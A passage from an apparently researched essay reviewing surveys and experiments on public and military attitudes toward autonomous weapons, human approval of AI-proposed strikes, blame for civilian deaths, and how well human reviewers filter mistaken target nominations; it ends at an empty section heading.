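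The share of people who chose "cannot assess" for all six uses was under 8 per cent in China and Taiwan but 28.5 per cent in France. People with stronger principled opposition were more likely to give no rating, so the averages in the table probably overstate support a little. The researchers estimated the missing answers in their main models, although some of these people may not have formed an opinion to estimate. The results barely changed when they were left out.

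### Agreement that costs nothing

The officer might need ten minutes to check the truck beside the farmhouse, which, if it is a launcher, could fire on a nearby base in five. A respondent who tells Morning Consult that a human should always make the final decision doesn't have to think about the soldiers at that base. The statement doesn't mention delay, casualties or an enemy whose weapons don't wait for human approval. Agreeing with it has no consequences for the respondent, and most people want to sound careful about killing.

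The answers still have some value, because anyone who wanted machines to decide could have said so without consequences. Only 7 per cent did in the Fox News poll. The most secure finding is therefore that hardly any Americans actively want AI alone to decide whom to kill. A politician who openly proposed it would have few supporters in either party, and a spokesman who promises that AI won't decide alone is telling people something they want to hear.

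The majorities can't show how much people would give up for a human decision. Taken literally, a rule covering every use of lethal force would forbid a warship's automatic defence against aircraft, and it's unlikely that 79 per cent of Americans had considered this. Support may be weaker than it looks, because in the answers about Anthropic it shrank among Republicans as soon as the choice involved something else they valued.

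We also can't tell from these majorities what people think a final decision involves. The Israeli source who said he spent 20 seconds on each target made a final decision every time, and so did Cox when he spotted a mistake in a file and stopped a strike. A respondent who imagines Cox's kind of review may be appalled to learn that a promise of human approval also covers the 20-second kind. ARI came closest to drawing this distinction when it asked about "meaningful human judgment", but it didn't define "meaningful" and contrasted such judgment only with leaving everything to AI.

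Most pollsters made people choose between a human and a machine, although armies mostly plan to use both. In March, Quinnipiac asked about reading medical scans and included a combination of the two as an option. Eighty-one per cent chose the combination, 14 per cent a human alone and 3 per cent AI alone. The result may not carry over to targeting, because soldiers often lack the time that patients have for a second opinion. But it suggests that some people who ask for a human decision want an extra check more than they want a human in charge.

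Finally, people's answers don't show whether better software would change their minds. In ITIF's poll, 75 per cent said AI was "not yet reliable enough" for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight, but someone who thinks no machine should ever kill could also agree with that. To find out, researchers have to describe a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier and ask people whether they would still want the soldier to decide.

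## Does that preference survive when the machine is more accurate?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an early experiment on this question in 2016. He asked some Americans a version of Carpenter's 2013 question and first gave others extra information, for instance that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Among those who got no extra information, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support rose when he described the weapons as more necessary. He concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons offend the public conscience.

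This result doesn't show that people would accept a machine because it spared more civilians, since a weapon can be effective without limiting harm to civilians. But Horowitz's conclusion started an argument about what it would mean if people did accept one for that reason.

### Carpenter and Horowitz on the public conscience

In Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter accepted that people's answers had changed but denied that this was evidence about their conscience. If a pollster tells people that a bomb is about to go off and that torture will find it, more of them will endorse torture. Yet most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency. Conscience is supposed to hold people back when breaking a moral rule would be useful, so she wasn't surprised that some changed their answers after an expert told them how useful breaking it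 would be.

She also thought Horowitz gave people one-sided information. He told them about protecting troops and the weapons' effectiveness, but not about civilian deaths or malfunctioning robots, which her own respondents had worried about. She cited Sarah Kreps's research on drone polls, many of which assumed that the strikes were legal and effective. Support fell when the questions left out those assumptions, and fell further when they mentioned civilian casualties.

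Carpenter added that 50 per cent of Horowitz's respondents still opposed the weapons after Horowitz had presented them as necessary and effective. That is no lower than the 48 per cent who opposed them without that information. If the two figures are comparable, the extra support came from people who had been unsure.

Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, only to test whether context changes opinion. Because most people know little about these weapons and will form their views while politicians and campaigners argue about them, he thought it sensible to test the arguments they were likely to hear. He denied that all the information he gave respondents favoured the weapons, since he had told some that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. Carpenter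 had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons, so Horowitz had not described them as worse. He added that a plain question about autonomous weapons can't separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons, because a pacifist would oppose the weapons whether or not they were autonomous.

His most important reply was that moral judgments can take account of consequences. Carpenter partly agreed. She wrote that somebody who supports autonomous weapons because they might protect civilians better than soldiers do has a moral reason, not a self-interested one. So it matters why people change their minds. Americans who accept a robot because it keeps American soldiers safe may be putting their interests ahead of their conscience. Horowitz's experiment mostly tested whether people change their minds to protect soldiers. Testing whether they would do so to protect civilians needs an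 experiment about mistakes.

### A choice between two drones

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a June 2022 experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and two colleagues at Charles University in Prague, with 999 Americans recruited online. Participants read that their country had joined a United Nations-mandated force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a suspected training camp in a nearby village, and the commander could send one of two drones. A human pilot would control the first remotely and choose the target, while a computer program would do both for the second without further human input. Either drone would keep the force's own troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents.

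Participants said which drone the commander should use. Anyone who answered "neither" then had to pick one, so choosing a drone didn't mean approving of the strike.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of about 200. The first group read nothing about how often each drone made mistakes. The second read that, in previous operations, both had carried the same risk of misidentifying civilians. The third read the same thing, plus a statement that officers would be held accountable. The fourth read that the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier, and the fifth that it was much riskier. The researchers kept all the stated risks fairly low, because a strike that would probably kill many civilians might have seemed indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out.

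They reported the differences between groups as odds ratios. If 20 out of 100 people choose the autonomous drone, the odds of choosing it are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds are doubled. The table leaves out the group that read about accountable officers. Only the 7 per cent share was reported, and the others are approximations calculated from the odds ratios.

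| Stated risk to civilians | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.2 | about 66% |

The tenfold rise in the odds means that the number of people choosing the machine rose from about 13 in 100 to about 61. That is less than a tenfold rise in the number of people, but still a very large change for one piece of information. Most participants who read that the machine was even modestly safer for civilians chose it.

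The other two steps are much less certain. A difference as large as the last one would turn up by chance about three times in ten even if the size of the machine's advantage had no effect. The doubling in the second row is statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when the researchers exclude people who misremembered the stated risk or weight the sample to resemble the American population.

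A small advantage may have mattered so much, and a larger one added so little, because participants considered which drone was safer, not by how much. The stated risk was also the only new information the researchers gave these groups about the drones, which probably made it seem more important than it would in a news report with many other details.

About a third of the last group still chose the human pilot, although they had read that the human-piloted drone was much more likely to hit civilians. Heller would let a machine fight wherever it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do, a position which implies that these people chose more civilian deaths.

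By human sign-off, officials usually mean that a person reviews a target that software has proposed. None of the groups read about that arrangement, because the pilot chose the target himself. The experiment shows how people choose between a human and a machine, but not whether they would want an officer to check the machine.

### Accountable officers

The third group read the statement closest to an official assurance, which said that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk to civilians and would be held accountable if the strike killed civilians unlawfully. If people dislike autonomous weapons because nobody answers for the deaths, this should have made the autonomous drone more attractive. About 16% of this group chose it, compared with about 13% of the group that read only about equal risk. The difference, an odds ratio of 1.22, could easily be due to chance.

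This tests accountability, not sign-off, because the officers only had to answer for the result. The program still chose the target, and participants had no reason to think anyone would approve its choice.

The test of accountability also has a weakness, because the officers seem to have been accountable for the strike whichever drone carried it out. If so, the statement may have reassured people equally about both drones, which would not affect which one they chose. A better version would name an officer who was accountable only for the autonomous drone.

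Other evidence in the same study suggests that accountability had little to do with the choice. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55 per cent thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. Most respondents therefore shared Sparrow's worry when asked about it, but those who did were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. When the first group in the main experiment explained their choices in their own words, only 8 of 216 mentioned responsibility.

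### Whether dignity mattered

A month after the experiment, the researchers questioned 836 of the participants again to measure how much they cared about human dignity. They asked, for example, whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and whether having a machine carry out executions autonomously would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored higher were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But this relationship was not statistically significant in the two groups where that drone was the safer one. Some people who cared about dignity were apparently willing to set it aside to protect civilians.

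These participants didn't seem to have the philosophers' idea in mind, either. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the drones, though 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a program to kill than for a human pilot to. In the main experiment, nobody in the first group used the word "dignity" to explain their choice. One wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", which is close to what Asaro and Heyns argue, but without their vocabulary.

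### Whether the result holds outside the United States

In a 2026 follow-up, *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The enemy in the 2022 experiment, Boko Haram, might have made participants unusually willing to use any weapon. Some of the researchers work at Peace Research Center Prague, whose summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries and that the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Support was highest in China, as it was in the nine-country survey.

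This makes it much less likely that the first result was specific to Americans or to terrorists. The researchers also registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the answers.

An experiment in Japan found much more support for autonomous weapons from the start. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, asked people to imagine that they were a decision-maker in Country A, which was fighting in a city in Country B. If they sent soldiers, the casualties would be 10 of their own soldiers, 100 enemy soldiers and 100 of Country B's civilians. If they used autonomous weapons, Country A would have no casualties and Country B would have 100 in total. Of the 445 people in the final sample, 48.8 per cent would use the autonomous weapons, 24 per cent would not, and the rest found it difficult to decide.

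Of the same people, 57.1 per cent would use remotely controlled weapons. Arai and Matsumoto call the small difference insignificant, although a standard comparison of two percentages in samples of this size would count it as significant. When Rosendorf and his colleagues told Americans that the two drones carried equal risk, nearly nine in ten chose the one with a human pilot.

The question format may explain much of the contrast. The Americans had to choose between two drones, so a large majority for the human operator could reflect only a slight preference. The Japanese judged each weapon separately against sending soldiers, so many who would have preferred a human operator could accept both. The countries also differ, and Arai and Matsumoto discarded nearly two-thirds of their 1,200 responses for poor quality, so their remaining respondents may have understood the subject better than most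 people.

The Japanese answers also show that people may not accept the numbers they are given. Country B would have 100 casualties in total if autonomous weapons were used, but 100 among civilians alone if soldiers were used. The autonomous weapons therefore could not have increased civilian casualties, yet 37 per cent of respondents believed they would. These respondents may not have worked out the comparison, or they may not have trusted the figures.

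People's choices were closely related to their beliefs about civilian casualties. Of those who thought autonomous weapons would reduce civilian casualties, 78 per cent would use the weapons, compared with 41 per cent of those who expected an increase. Part of this may be because people who already liked the weapons expected them to cause fewer casualties.

Among those who would use the weapons, 47 per cent chose protecting Country A's soldiers as their reason, the most common answer, and 36 per cent chose protecting civilians. Among those who would not, nearly half chose the reason that killing by machine is against human dignity, and about 30 per cent chose that machines can't be held responsible. Arai and Matsumoto offered dignity as one of a few ready-made reasons, whereas the American participants had to think of their own. Carpenter would probably trust the American method more. Horowitz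 replies, fairly, that people often struggle to put their moral attitudes into words and may recognise a reason they could not have supplied.

### What rivals are doing

Considerations other than accuracy can also outweigh a preference for human decisions. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 study of 2,500 Americans, people became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons after reading that other countries were already developing them. This fits the Gallup poll that Axios reported, but it is stronger evidence because the researchers compared people who read the information with people who didn't.

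The information had this effect whether the other countries were rivals or allies. Fear of attack can't easily explain why information about allies had the same effect, so some respondents may have taken other countries' interest as a sign that the weapons were useful or normal. Competition from abroad did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A person can consistently want every country to keep humans in charge without wanting their own to be the only one that does.

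A government that wanted to stop requiring human approval could therefore argue either that its machines made fewer mistakes or that its enemies had already stopped requiring it. The claim about mistakes would be a moral argument if it were true, but what the enemies had done would give villagers under the drone no reason to think the strike more legitimate.

### A sign of accuracy, or valuable in itself

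These findings fit two explanations of why people want a human to decide. People may treat a human decision as a sign of accuracy, in which case they have no reason to insist on one once they know the machine makes fewer mistakes. Or they may value a human decision in itself, and believe it makes a strike better even if the same people die.

A lot of evidence supports the first explanation. Rosendorf and his colleagues asked another 300 Americans to estimate how likely each drone was to misidentify its target. The average guess was about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. The more favourably people rated the autonomous drone's accuracy, the more likely they were to choose it. In the first group of the main experiment, most of those who chose the human pilot gave reasons to do with mistakes. One didn't believe AI was "advanced enough to properly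 distinguish between targets yet", so better technology could presumably change that person's mind.

But people also preferred the human when they had no reason to expect greater accuracy. In the survey of 300, those who thought the two drones were about equally accurate were still more likely to choose the remote-controlled one, as were participants who read that the risks were equal. People who thought killing by a program was less ethical were also more likely to choose the human pilot, even after the researchers controlled for beliefs about accuracy and effectiveness. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) found that a system's level of autonomy hardly changed how reliable Americans thought it was, which is surprising if people want a human mainly for reliability. Carpenter's respondents had also objected mostly on moral grounds, as she described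 in Good Authority.

The large switch to the safer machine doesn't prove that the first explanation is right. A participant may think that a human ought to decide and also think that it matters more to avoid killing villagers, just as someone who breaks a promise in order to drive an injured neighbour to hospital can still value keeping promises. The switch shows that most participants would not give up much safety for a human decision, but it leaves open whether they would give up a little.

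The people who stayed with the human pilot do not prove the second explanation either. Some may have valued his decision enough to accept more civilian deaths, while others may have doubted the researchers' claim that a computer was safer. The researchers did ask participants to recall the stated risk, but people can remember a number without believing it. Disbelief is a serious possibility, since 37 per cent of Japanese respondents expected an impossible rise in civilian casualties.

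People also have different reasons for their views. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two national surveys of Americans to sort people by whether they hold their view as a moral conviction, and by whether they care about the weapon's inherent character or its results. In an earlier version, *Morally Opposed?* (2020), they named four types. People guided by moral instinct think it wrong for a machine to kill, whatever the result. People concerned with moral outcomes have equally strong convictions about who gets hurt. Those concerned with operational outcomes want to know whether the weapon works, and technology sceptics distrust the weapon without moral conviction.

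Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common and that opponents were a mixed group. Some attitudes depended on results, especially whether civilians would be protected, so part of the moral opposition is probably conditional and could fade if the machines improved.

The most plausible reading is that many people expect a human to make fewer mistakes and also slightly prefer a human decision for its own sake, but that a modest gain in safety outweighs this preference. A minority, perhaps as large as a third in the American experiment, either still prefer a human decision when it means more harm to civilians or don't believe that it does. The available experiments don't show how many people are in each of these two groups.

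### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would vary human approval and accuracy independently. Suppose software alone mistakes 4 in every 100 farm trucks for rocket launchers. One group of respondents would read that the software attacks by itself with this error rate. A second group would read that an officer approves every attack and that the error rate is still 4 in 100. A third would read that the officer sometimes overrules the software when it is right, raising the error rate to 6 in 100.

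If people want the officer only because he prevents mistakes, they should find the first two versions equally acceptable and the third worse. If they value his decision in itself, they should prefer the second version to the first. The researchers could measure how much people value his decision by raising the error rate in the third version step by step until they no longer want the officer. They would also have to ask respondents how many mistakes they expected, to find out who believed the figures.

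Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) ran a similar experiment with other weapons in *Too brutal for war*. They showed 1,046 Americans descriptions of military strikes and randomly varied the type of weapon, its effectiveness and the expected number of civilian casualties. Each feature varied separately, so they could estimate its individual effect. The number of casualties mattered most, but people also had a clear order of preference among weapons, from cyberattacks at the top to nuclear weapons at the bottom. They often supported a strike with a weapon they preferred over one that was more effective or killed fewer people.

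So people can object to a type of weapon for reasons beyond its expected results, even when they are shown the figures. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, and it would be risky to assume that they carry a stigma like that of nerve gas. The authors treat the type of weapon partly as a shortcut people use to judge how indiscriminate it is, which is another version of the difficulty about signs of accuracy.

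*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a study plan registered in May 2026, comes closer to what is needed. About 1,500 Americans would choose between a system in which humans decide and one that uses AI, in either warfare or the courts. The first choice assumes equal results. The researchers would then improve the AI's results in steps, from 1 per cent up to 100 per cent for those who keep refusing, separately for military success, civilian protection and cost. Anyone who refuses every offer is a "never-switcher".

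Unlike ordinary polls, the planned study also tests whether people will give up money to act on their views. The researchers set aside $100 for Stop Killer Robots, and participants in the warfare groups can leave that donation unchanged, raise it, lower it or cancel it. Anyone who changes it gives up part or all of a small bonus, although only one randomly chosen participant's decision takes effect. If people say autonomous weapons horrify them but won't risk 75 cents to oppose them, their objection may be weaker than they claim.

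Half of the participants read about AI that acts alone, and half about AI under human oversight. If fewer people in the second group refuse an AI system that performs as well as humans, that would be fairly direct evidence that they value human involvement for more than its results. But Chan and Kurtis define oversight as a human who "authorizes or can override each decision", which covers both a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The experiment could therefore show that people value oversight without showing that they value having a human approve each decision.

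## How human control changes trust and blame

People may react differently to strikes by a human and by a machine even if they expect both to make equally many mistakes, because they can trust and blame a person in ways that make less sense for a machine. Zwald and colleagues measured these reactions separately in three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much a machine did without its human operator, from full human control to full autonomy, and asked about the system's reliability, interpersonal trust (the kind one person places in another) and how much a drone's operator was to blame when a mistake killed civilians. The level of autonomy hardly changed people's views of reliability, but interpersonal trust and blame of the operator both fell as the machine did more by itself.

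Human control therefore seems to increase trust, which benefits the government before anything goes wrong, but it also means that the officer who approved the strike gets much of the blame if something does.

Part of this result is almost true by definition, because an operator who does less gives people less to trust or blame. It would matter more if people stopped blaming any human once a machine was in charge, or started blaming different people.

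### When a machine kills a civilian

Other experiments with military scenarios suggest that people go on blaming humans, but they disagree about how much a more capable machine relieves them.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, asked 282 people to read about a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. A commanding officer ordered a technical operator to send in an armed humanoid robot. In circumstances that were not fully clear, the robot fired its machine gun, and the soldiers who followed found two dead men and a wounded girl, who later died. Half the participants read that the robot was highly sophisticated, while the rest read about a more basic model with worse sensors, poorer recognition of people and objects, and a different degree of human oversight.

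People blamed the sophisticated robot more than the basic one (3.53 against 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 7). Average blame for the officer was about 5.0 in both cases. Average blame for the operator was 4.90 with the basic robot and 4.73 with the sophisticated one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result may not contradict Zwald's. Human oversight was only one of several differences between the two robots, and in both versions one person gave the order and another deployed the machine. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a modest fall in blame.

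McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found a pattern closer to Zwald's. People blamed soldiers who caused harm themselves more than soldiers who had handed their duties to autonomous robots. As the soldier became less involved, or knew less about the programming behind the harm, people shifted blame to others. But people can blame an operator less and still blame him more than anyone else. In *Hazardous machinery*, the humans got far more blame than even the sophisticated robot. A University of Houston thesis, *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, reports that people tended to blame the human for civilian deaths at every level of automation.

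These findings only partly address Sparrow's responsibility gap. The participants had little difficulty finding someone to blame, but that doesn't make their choice fair. An operator who deployed a robot on somebody else's order may have had as little control as Sparrow feared.

### Blame for refusing

An officer who approves strikes is useful as a safeguard only if he sometimes refuses one. People may blame him for that as well.

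*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, describes an experiment based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. In the scenario, terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike to kill them, but the blast would endanger a child. Each of the 720 participants read that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI decided either to launch the missile or to cancel the strike. They then said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated how much blame it deserved, from 0 to 100.

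Many people rejected the idea that a machine could make a moral decision. The researchers excluded them from the analysis, which removed 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. The results for machines therefore describe only people willing to judge a machine. The table gives the share of the remaining participants who called each decision morally wrong.

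| Who decided | Cancelling was wrong | Launching was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

The blame ratings followed the same pattern. Participants generally assigned more blame for cancelling than for launching, but this gap was about 14 points larger for the pilot than for the machines. In a second study, where the only machine was an AI, the gap was about 19 points larger for the pilot.

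This wasn't because people expected different conduct from humans. Between 80 and 83 per cent said the agent should launch, whether it was the pilot, the drone or the AI. Malle and his colleagues think people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command. His superiors had approved the launch, so he had an excuse for going ahead and less of an excuse for going against them. People may have seen the machines as outside that chain.

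A third study gave this explanation some support. When the pilot had checked with his commanders and received full authority to decide, people blamed him 8.5 points more for cancelling than for launching, compared with more than 20 points for an ordinary pilot. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

An officer who expects more blame for stopping an approved strike than for letting it go ahead has a personal reason not to intervene, which could make human approval less reliable at preventing bad strikes. Publicly giving reviewers explicit authority to refuse might reduce that pressure.

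The scenario is a special case, though, because nobody doubted that the targets were terrorists about to attack, and the pilot's only reason to cancel was the child. An officer who refuses to strike the truck because it may belong to a farmer doubts that it is a valid target. People might well forgive him more easily than the pilot, particularly if he turned out to be right.

### Whether the institution escapes

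Elish's moral crumple zone predicts who escapes blame as well as who receives it. An officer's sign-off protects an army or a software company only if blaming the officer leads people to blame the army or company less.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which a total of 628 people read about harm where a human and a machine had each played an independent part. Only some of the scenarios were military; others involved settings such as automated driving and medicine. In the first two studies, people put more blame on the one that had violated a norm, and this applied equally to humans and machines. In the third, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

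So if an officer approved a strike in breach of the rules, people might overlook some of the software's mistakes. But his relationship to the software differs from those in these studies, because he depends on its output when he decides.

Research on civilian cars with shared control comes closer to that relationship. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people judged accidents and blamed the human more than the intelligent car when both had made mistakes. That is roughly what Elish would predict. But drivers can usually see the road for themselves, while an officer may have only what the software shows him.

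Neither study shows how blaming the officer affects the blame placed on the officer's superiors. The raid in *Hazardous machinery* hints that blaming an operator does not shield his commander. Participants who blamed the operator more also tended to blame the commanding officer more (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match), so they did not treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided between the two men. But some people may simply blame everybody more, so the correlation can't rule out that a culpable operator somewhat reduces the blame on his commander.

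A direct test would present the same mistaken strike with and without an officer's approval, then measure how much people blamed the commander, the government and the company. The accountable-officer group in Rosendorf's study doesn't provide that test, because its participants chose between drones before any strike. For now, the evidence that human control exposes the operator to blame is considerably better than the evidence that it protects the institution from blame.

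### How responsible the overseer feels

An officer's sense of responsibility may matter more to the people in the farmhouse than the public's opinion of him, because it could affect how carefully he looks at the screen before approving a strike. The closest experiment on this involved parcels rather than lethal force.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone during ten short flights. On each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the screen showed six actions. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some could choose any of the six. For others, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available on the first nine flights, but on the tenth every action led to a crash.

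Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt they had known less and done less to cause it. Nobody could have saved the drone on the last flight, so the difference probably came from whether people believed they had a choice. Those with one action did not hold the AI's developer any more responsible. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's own responsibility, reporting no change in its summary and a significant one in its results.

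Participants felt about as responsible with two available actions as with six. That is encouraging, because software could remove many bad options without making the overseer feel like a bystander. But Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could add a worthless alternative just to make the overseer feel that they had chosen. In targeting, a screen might let an officer choose between two weapons for destroying the truck but offer no way to ask the more important question of whether it is a launcher.

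The single-action group also made the best decisions on the first nine flights, as would be expected when the AI had already found the right answer. The groups with more choice did no better or worse than one another. The single-action arrangement therefore improved safety but weakened responsibility, at least while the AI was right.

The comparison with a strike is weakest for refusals. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. An officer who refuses a strike can usually leave the truck alone or keep watching it, so even a single proposed strike gives him more of a choice than the participants had. If his superiors expected him to approve nearly everything, his position would be much closer to the participants'.

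The participants were not trained overseers, and nobody could get hurt. Still, their answers are troubling alongside those about the military robot, whose operator was blamed nearly as much as the officer who gave the order. An approving officer could take public blame for a decision that hardly felt like his own.

### What makes officers trust AI

Promises of human control are also made to soldiers, who have to work with the AI systems. Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed students there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. Future generals and admirals come from among these students, but his respondents were volunteers from two colleges and do not represent the American military as a whole.

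Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful enemy. He randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, precision, degree of human control, expected casualties and who regulated it. Nearly 100 officers each rated their trust in nine versions, so he could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

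Officers' trust averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 when human and machine shared control, and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust was also lower for manually operated systems than for shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Officers were especially wary of fully autonomous systems that carried out strikes. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

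Precision and civilian deaths affected officers' trust at least as much as human control did. Trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, a slightly larger gap than for control. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. These comparisons depend on how extreme each feature could get, and one officer mentioned a system that might cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties. But the pattern resembles that of the Americans who chose between two drones, who also preferred to have a human involved but cared more about who would die.

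Regulation also raised trust. Officers trusted systems under American or international regulation about equally (0.66 and 0.67), and more than unregulated ones. There was weaker evidence that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI also trusted it more. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame. If so, officers may want politicians to take responsibility for these systems, just as critics accuse institutions of wanting operators to.

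Lushenko defines trust as an expectation that the technology will perform reliably. If the officers in his study used that definition, they differ from the American public in Zwald's experiments, whose views of reliability barely changed with a system's autonomy. But the officers only rated how much they trusted or distrusted each system, and some clearly had more than reliability in mind. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

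It is also somewhat unclear what kind of AI the results cover. Lushenko's journal article is about strategic decisions, such as those national leaders make in a crisis, but the survey's scenario mentions only a new technology that the army uses in a war. He had earlier presented the survey, in an account for the Modern War Institute, as evidence about AI on the battlefield. That interpretation fits the scenario better and makes the results more relevant to targeting.

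The same account describes a follow-up with nearly 500 cadets in November 2023. They trusted AI more than the older officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, which misidentify more targets, particularly when the systems contributed a lot to the mission. The cadets had grown up with digital technology, but they also had far less military experience, so we can't tell from this comparison whether they will become more cautious as their careers progress.

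### Supporting a system without trusting it

Officers can also back a system they don't trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports another experiment from the same month at the two colleges. Four groups of officers read about AI used for either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group, the baseline, read a version that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. All five groups rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

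Officers' trust in strategic AI was 18.8 per cent below the baseline when a machine oversaw it and 10.5 per cent below when a human did. The baseline was the level of trust in the group that had read nothing about oversight. Human oversight apparently reduced the distrust but did not eliminate it, though the mention of strategic decisions may have lowered officers' trust whether a human or a machine was in charge.

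The officers supported battlefield AI most when it was used for tactical decisions under machine oversight, with support about 6.5 per cent above the baseline. Yet they trusted this use significantly less than they supported it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and thinks it arises because officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. He worries that they feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that goes against their own preferences.

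The paradox may be smaller than its name suggests. A commander can want a weapon because the enemy will be fast, and still expect it to fail sometimes. So strong support for a targeting system among an army's officers doesn't show that they trust it. An officer who distrusts the system might check its recommendations more carefully before approving them, if the speed for which the army bought it leaves him enough time.

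## Does the approving human stop wrong strikes?

Officers who distrust targeting software may check it more carefully, but this protects people only if they reject mistaken targets more often than valid ones. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* lists greater precision first among the reasons to involve a human in targeting decisions. That claim should be easier to test than the moral arguments for human approval, because it depends on how many mistakes a reviewer catches.

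### What a useful reviewer does

In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, perhaps farm trucks labelled as rocket launchers. A careful reviewer rejects half of the wrong nominations and, by mistake, a tenth of the right ones. That leaves 50 wrong targets among 860 approved, or 5.8 per cent. A hurried reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the wrong nominations and 2 per cent of the right ones, which leaves 95 wrong targets among 977, or 9.7 per cent. If nobody reviewed the list, the figure would be 10 per cent.

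To do the same sum with other numbers, let *w* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of right nominations that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then:

Share of approved strikes that are wrong = *w*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)]

If *c* and *r* are equal, the share of approved targets that are wrong is still *w*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 30 per cent of both the right and the wrong ones leaves 70 wrong targets among 700, which is still 10 per cent. Fewer people die by mistake, but only because there are fewer strikes, and the army could have achieved that by nominating fewer targets. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that the review is good.

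Even the careful reviewer is wrong most of the time when he rejects a target. Of the 140 he rejects, 90 are real launchers. His superiors may never hear about the 50 farmers he saved, but they will hear about any of the launchers that later fire on his own side.

The 10 per cent error rate is made up, although it matches the one reported for Lavender. Real rates could be much higher. Tech Brew cites American military tests in which Maven, as of 2024, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts. Those tests measured object recognition, such as telling a truck from a tree, not the accuracy of finished nominations, and the software may have improved since. But if 40 per cent of nominations were wrong, 27 per cent of those the careful reviewer approved would still be wrong.

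The number of nominations matters as much as the reviewer's care. Suppose the software produces 10,000 nominations instead of 1,000, with the same error rate. A reviewer who still catches half of the 1,000 wrong ones approves 500 wrong strikes. These make up 5.8 per cent of the strikes he approves, as before, but there are more than five times as many of them as the hurried reviewer let through from the shorter list. To get back to 50, he would have to catch 95 per cent of the mistakes.

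### Suspicion of the machine

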